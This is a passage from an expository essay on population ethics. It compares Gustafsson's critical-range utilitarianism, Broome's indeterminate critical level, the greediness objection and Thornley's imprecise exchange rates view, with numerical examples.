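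Arrhenius doubts that any such conflict is necessary. The best things in people's lives might be the same in both populations, with only the suffering spread more evenly. He also shows that we can reach the more equal population through steps in which one of the best-off people loses slightly and many of the worst-off each gain at least as much. It is hard to see why every such trade should be imprecise, however many people gain. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* makes a related objection to a proposal by Hájek and Rabinowicz, arguing that they can block a similar sequence in a principled way only by giving implausible weight to inequality. They would then have to deny that a population is worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off than anyone in the first.

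These objections don't apply to Gustafsson's theory, which never makes populations of the same size incomparable. Parfit keeps Dominance Addition and gives up the step that equalises well-being, whereas Gustafsson always keeps that step. Incomparability in his theory can only block the addition of undistinguished lives.

### An indeterminate critical level

In a later paper, Gustafsson compares his theory with John Broome's alternative. On Broome's view, there is a single critical level somewhere in a range, but it is indeterminate where. A claim is determinately true if it is true wherever in the range we place the critical level. If both theories use the same range, they match closely. Whenever Gustafsson's theory makes two populations incomparable, Broome's makes it indeterminate how they compare.

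Broome also argues against combining incomparability with vagueness. The top of a critical range is presumably vague. For a life near the top, it may be indeterminate whether adding it makes the world better, although it definitely doesn't make the world worse. Broome holds that if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it must also be indeterminate whether y is better than x. If so, a range of incomparability can't have vague boundaries. Rabinowicz answers with a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally excellent except that one has greater rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts toward being a better philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the more eloquent one is better, but the other one definitely isn't.

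Rabinowicz adds a reason to prefer incomparability. He thinks one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it. If there is only one critical level, only one way to rank worlds is permissible, even if it is indeterminate which. That seems dogmatic to him, since people might reasonably set the threshold for welcoming new lives somewhat higher or lower.

Gustafsson's own argument concerns the Disjunctive Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that either the Repugnant Conclusion or its mirror image is true. Suppose the neutral level is 0. If the critical level is 0 or lower, enough lives just above 0 are better than A. If it is above 0, enough lives just below 0 are worse than Bad A. So one of the two conclusions is true wherever the critical level is. On Broome's view, this makes the disjunction determinately true, although neither half is determinately true. The same holds if indeterminacy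 is just ignorance of the exact level. Gustafsson argues that the disjunction is repugnant because any ranking that makes either half true is repugnant. A defender of Broome could reply that no population of barely good lives is determinately better than A, and that only definite rankings of this kind are repugnant.

Gustafsson says his theory avoids the disjunction because it makes both halves false. But in this paper he states the Repugnant Conclusion in terms of barely good lives, and he concedes in the 2020 paper that his theory entails that version. If "barely good" means just above a level that isn't good, the 901 lives at +11 make the Repugnant Conclusion true. Likewise, 901 lives at −11 are worse than Bad A, which makes the mirrored conclusion true. On this reading, his theory entails both halves of the disjunction and loses its claimed advantage over Broome's.

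The argument works if "barely good" means good but only slightly better than some bad life. Such lives are possible on Broome's theory, which has a single neutral level, but not on Gustafsson's, where the range separates good lives from bad ones. Gustafsson could also restate the argument using lives that are barely not bad and, in the mirrored conclusion, lives that are barely not good. Either repair preserves a real difference between the theories. But the argument then no longer covers the barely-good version in the 2020 paper's sense, and the case for accepting that version depends on the width of the range.

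Broome's theory also has an advantage that is missing from the argument. The Weak Repugnant Conclusion is definitely true on Gustafsson's theory but indeterminate on Broome's, because A is better than any number of lives just above 0 if the critical level is near the top of the range.

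## Short lives, empty lives and the greediness objection

So far the theory has taken each life's well-being level as given. That level presumably depends on how the person fares from moment to moment, and if we add up the moments, a version of the Repugnant Conclusion arises within a single life. Eighty years at +10 per year total 800, and a life at +0.01 per year exceeds that total if it lasts more than 80,000 years. A long enough life that is barely good throughout would therefore be better for you than an excellent life of normal length. Gustafsson calls this the Personal Repugnant Conclusion and thinks it is as repugnant as the original.

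A natural remedy is a critical range for moments. A moment is undistinguished for you if a life ending just before it is incomparable, for you, with one ending just after it. Gustafsson finds such moments plausible because his own state is sometimes neither pleasant nor painful, and remains neither after getting slightly better or worse. Since adding an undistinguished moment to a life produces a life incomparable with the original, he gives up the assumption that all lives are comparable.

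### One range for moments and one for lives

Suppose the range for moments runs from −1 to +1 per year and there is no separate range for lives. A life at −0.9, however long, is then never better than eighty years at +10. But any life spent above +1 is good, even if it lasts ten seconds. About 23 billion people who each live for ten seconds at +2 are a better population than ten people who each live for eighty years at +10. Gustafsson calls the general result the Temporal Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, there is a better one whose members live for only a few seconds, at a barely good level throughout.

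Widening the range would make barely good moments better, but Gustafsson doesn't think this solves the problem. Some short periods clearly made his own life better. It is still implausible that for any population, there is a better one whose members live only as long as one of those periods lasted and are only as well off as he was then.

His solution, Dual Undistinguished Critical-Range Utilitarianism, has one range for moments and another for lives. With m as the critical level for moments and w as the critical level for lives, the formula is

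value of a life = [sum, over every period in the life, of (level − m) × duration] − w

The value of a population is the sum of the values of its lives. One population is better than another if and only if its value is higher for every combination of m and w in the two ranges. A life is good for the person who lives it if its value is positive for every combination, and bad if negative for every combination. Otherwise it is undistinguished, since no life has a value of exactly 0 for every combination.

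In the following examples, the range is −1 to +1 per year for moments and −10 to +10 for lives.

| Life | Lowest value | Highest value | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at +2 | −9 | 13 | Undistinguished |
| Fifty years at +2 | 40 | 160 | Good |
| One year at −10 | −21 | 1 | Undistinguished |
| Eighty years at −10 | −890 | −710 | Bad |

A life of one year at +2 is undistinguished, although every moment of it is good. At that level, a life has to last more than ten years to be good. In the vector picture, a life of d years has 10 units of undistinguishedness for being alive at all and one more for each year, or 10 + d in total.

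The result for one year at −10 is harder to accept, because it would be strange to say that a miserable life was too short to be bad, even if we might say that a happy life was too short to be good.

The ten-second lives are now undistinguished, so no number of them is better than a population of good lives. But enough short, happy lives are still incomparable with a population in misery. For example, ten people who each spend eighty years at −10 are incomparable with 989 people who each live for one year at +2. Gustafsson replies that lives this short aren't good, even though there is nothing bad in them. In the paper as first printed, he conceded the objection by writing that it "should seem strange or repugnant" that enough undistinguished short lives are incomparable with many very bad ones. He changed "should" to "shouldn't" in a corrigendum.

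### Broome's greediness objection

When safer roads save people's lives, many of the survivors later have children and grandchildren. Economists valuing road safety generally count the benefit to the survivors but ignore the well-being of their descendants. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, attributes this to what he calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person at any of a wide range of well-being levels makes the world neither better nor worse. He argues that a shortage of resources can't explain the habit, because people who are already alive use resources too, and we don't want to be rid of them.

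The intuition can't mean that the new world is exactly as good as the old one, because, as with neutral lives, that could be true at only one level. The obvious alternative is that the two worlds are incomparable. Broome objects that neutrality would then be greedy, since adding people could cancel gains and losses elsewhere. Suppose the range for lives is −10 to +10, and consider three populations:

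- A is one person at 100.
- B is the same person at 100 and a second person at −5.
- C is the first person at 99 and the second at 1.

B is not worse than A, because the added life is within the range. C is better than B, because it has a higher total and is more equal. So C is not worse than A. But moving from A to C makes one person worse off and adds a life that was meant to be neutral. Intuitively, a bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall.

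The same can happen with much larger losses. If the first person falls from 100 to −100, adding 19 people at 1 is enough to keep the outcome from being worse.

In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome applies the argument to a case where we would like to ignore population. He cites research implying that, in a pessimistic scenario, climate change will be causing around 7 million deaths a year by 2100. Climate change will also affect how many people ever live, probably by a large number, because a change in the size of one generation usually carries over to later ones. If neutrality is greedy, this change in population will probably cancel the badness of the deaths, and climate change will not be bad overall. Broome finds this absurd, so he gives up the intuition of neutrality.

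He admits that giving it up is also uncomfortable. We would then have to evaluate the change in population, which might be good enough to outweigh the deaths. He suggests part of the intuition may survive as a claim about responsibility. For example, a couple might do nothing wrong by not having children, even if having a child would make the world better.

### Undistinguished additions

Gustafsson presents Broome's argument as a puzzle about four claims that can't all be true:

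- There is a range of levels at which adding a life makes a population neither better nor worse.
- If adding a life in this range makes a population neither better nor worse, the addition is neutral.
- If there is such a range, adding a life in it never leaves a population's value unchanged.
- Neutral additions do not make the new population incomparable with the old one.

If additions in the range make a population neither better nor worse, and don't leave its value unchanged, the resulting population is incomparable with the original. But neutral additions can't make it incomparable. Broome therefore denies that there is a range, while Gustafsson keeps the range and denies that the additions are neutral. They could instead be undistinguished, and then we should expect them to cancel some good and bad.

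Gustafsson also argues that the intuition itself requires the fourth category. Suppose Adam could live at either of two levels in the range. If his existence makes the world neither better nor worse, then his living at either level is neither good nor bad. But it is better that he live at the higher level. If his living at the lower level were neutral, his living at the higher level would therefore be good, which contradicts the intuition. So his living at the lower level is not good, bad or neutral.

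Rabinowicz had already defended greediness in 2009 by distinguishing two meanings of "neutral". If a neutral addition makes no difference to the value of the world, it can't cancel a loss. But Broome introduced the intuition as the claim that an addition makes the world neither better nor worse, and that claim doesn't rule out cancelling.

Rabinowicz adds that Broome's own theory, with its single but indeterminate critical level, is just as greedy. Suppose two people fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred people come into existence at 3. If the critical level is 1, the total rises from 68 to 204. If it is 3, the total falls from 64 to 0. When both levels are candidates, Broome has to say it is indeterminate whether this is a change for the worse. Broome accepts this but doesn't think it counts against him, because he doesn't offer indeterminacy as an interpretation of neutrality.

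These replies show that the intuition is compatible with greediness. They don't restore the permission to ignore population that made the intuition useful, though Broome's theory doesn't either. Gustafsson has a particular reason to worry about the size of the effect, because he needs a wide range to make the barely-good Repugnant Conclusion acceptable, and widening the range makes his theory greedier. With a range from −10 to +10, a difference of one million people can make populations incomparable despite a gap of 10 million in total well-being. Widening the range to −50 to +50 raises that gap to 50 million.

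### Lives with nothing bad in them

Thornley sharpens the objection by considering blank lives, which have no good or bad components. Suppose a blank life has a level of 0, and add 201 such lives to ten people at +100. At w = +10, this population's value is −1,110, while the value of ten people at −100 is −1,100. So ten wonderful lives, together with 201 lives in which nothing bad happens, are not better than ten lives of misery.

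The same is true if the added lives contain some happiness and no suffering. If they are at +1, it takes 223 of them. Moving the range doesn't solve the problem, because if well-being can vary finely enough, any range with more than one level includes either some lives with happiness and no suffering or some with suffering and no happiness. In the second case, enough lives with only suffering can keep a miserable population from being worse than a wonderful one.

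Gustafsson can reply that a blank life can still affect a population's value because it has an undistinguished component, being alive. He could also exclude some blank lives. Thornley suggests imagining a blank period as dreamless sleep, but Gustafsson holds that a life of constant unconsciousness has no personal value for anyone.

This doesn't help with the happy lives, since happiness requires consciousness. On Gustafsson's view, any degree of consciousness gives a life the undistinguished component, so a single faint experience would let an otherwise unconscious life cancel up to 10 units of goodness. The component explains why a mildly happy life might fail to be good, but it is much less clear why enough mildly happy lives should cancel any amount of value. On the dual theory, longer blank lives are also greedier than short ones. A conscious but blank life of eighty years has 90 units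 of undistinguishedness.

Thornley also objects that a critical range gives too much importance to slight differences between simple happy lives. With the ranges used above, a life at +2 is good if it lasts ten years and a day but not if it lasts ten years less a day. At the least favourable combination of critical levels, the value of the longer life is slightly above 0 and that of the shorter one is slightly below. So no number of the shorter lives is better than a single longer one, even though a billion of them would contain far more happiness.

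Gustafsson can explain why there is a threshold, since the happiness in a life has to outweigh the undistinguished component before the life is good. He can also say that many shorter lives are incomparable with one longer life, so they needn't be worse. But the shorter and longer lives contain the same undistinguished component and nothing bad, so that component doesn't explain why two days of happiness should matter so much. Thornley thinks a break like this belongs between a life with some happiness and a life with none. Gustafsson could say that the boundary is vague, so no particular day marks it, but every way of making it precise would still produce such a pair of lives.

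A third objection concerns comparisons between lives. A turbulent life of great highs and lows may be neither better nor worse than a drab life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. Adding ketchup to the drab life need not change that, which suggests that the lives are incomparable rather than equally good. The range for moments allows this if one life is longer than the other. But if both last eighty years, we subtract the same amount, 80m + w, from each, so the life with the higher total is better.

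The undistinguished component does not help here, because it is the same in both lives. Gustafsson could let some moments contain more undistinguishedness than others, perhaps because they mix pleasure and pain. That would change the theory substantially, since his formula assumes that all moments are comparable.

### Imprecise exchange rates

Comparing the turbulent and drab lives involves a conflict between different goods and bads. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argues that such conflicts make incomparability plausible, and that a mere difference in numbers doesn't. If two things are only imprecisely comparable, and neither is better for that reason, each should be better than the other in some respect. But adding a good life doesn't seem to make a population worse in any respect.

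One might answer that each critical level is a respect in which populations can be better or worse. Nebel compares this to treating a pundit's opinion as a way of being a better president. Gustafsson's second dimension doesn't obviously provide the missing conflict either, because having more undistinguishedness isn't a way of being better or worse.

Thornley's alternative, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, starts with trade-offs within a life. If a child must eat a hundred peas to get dessert, eating them may be neither clearly worth doing nor clearly not worth doing. Removing one pea need not settle the matter. Thornley takes such cases as evidence that there is no precise rate at which some goods make up for some bads.

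In the simplest version, a pair (h, s) represents a life's quantities of happiness and suffering. If r is the weight on happiness, then

value of a life = r × h − (1 − r) × s

The value of a population is again the sum of the values of its lives. One life or population is at least as good as another if and only if its value is at least as high at every admissible weight. Suppose the admissible weights on happiness run from 0.4 to 0.6.

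| Weight on happiness | Life (4, 1) | Life (10, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The lives are incomparable, whether or not they are equally long. Raising the second to (10.1, 6) improves it, but it is still incomparable with (4, 1).

A blank life, (0, 0), has a value of 0 at every weight, so it is neutral and adding it doesn't change a population's value. A life with some happiness and no suffering has a positive value at every weight, so it is good and adding it always makes a population better. Slight differences between happy lives are also no longer given too much importance. For example, three lives with one second of happiness each are better than one life with two seconds.

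Greediness still arises with lives that mix happiness and suffering. The life (4, 3) has a value of −0.2 at one end of the range of weights and 1.2 at the other. A population of one life at (100, 0) and 501 lives at (4, 3) is not better than a population of one life at (0, 100). Thornley considers this less worrying, because a life must contain something bad to cancel goodness and something good to cancel badness.

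One drawback of the view is that some good lives are incomparable with lives that are neither good nor bad. For example, the life (1, 0) is good, but it is incomparable with the life (8, 7), which is neither good nor bad because its value ranges from −1 to 2. Thornley replies that this follows from claims we should be reluctant to deny, including the claim that a little happiness with nothing bad makes for a good life. Gustafsson can't use this drawback as an objection, because his dual theory has the same consequence. On that theory, fifty years at +1.3 is a good life, but it is incomparable with ninety years at +1, which is an undistinguished life.

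The more serious problem is repugnance. A life with no suffering is good however small its happiness, so 100,001 lives at (0.01, 0) are better than ten lives at (100, 0). A life at (0, 0.01) is bad, although it may differ from one at (0.01, 0) only in having the pain of a hangnail instead of the pleasure of a gumdrop. Gustafsson, Broome and Rabinowicz consider such consequences a reason to reject theories that allow strictly neutral lives.

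Thornley argues that the alternative is worse, because if we deny that such happy lives are good, lives with nothing bad in them can again cancel any amount of value. The problem is also limited to nearly blank lives. In a life with 6 units of suffering, for example, happiness has to rise from 4 to 9 to take the life from bad to good.

Thornley's last reply is that we tend to picture the wrong lives. A life of muzak and potatoes would bore anyone with an ordinary human psychology, and boredom is bad, so that life isn't (0.01, 0). We should instead imagine a life of dreamless sleep with a gumdrop's worth of pleasure added. This makes it easier to believe that the life contains nothing bad, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that enough such lives are better than ten wonderful ones.
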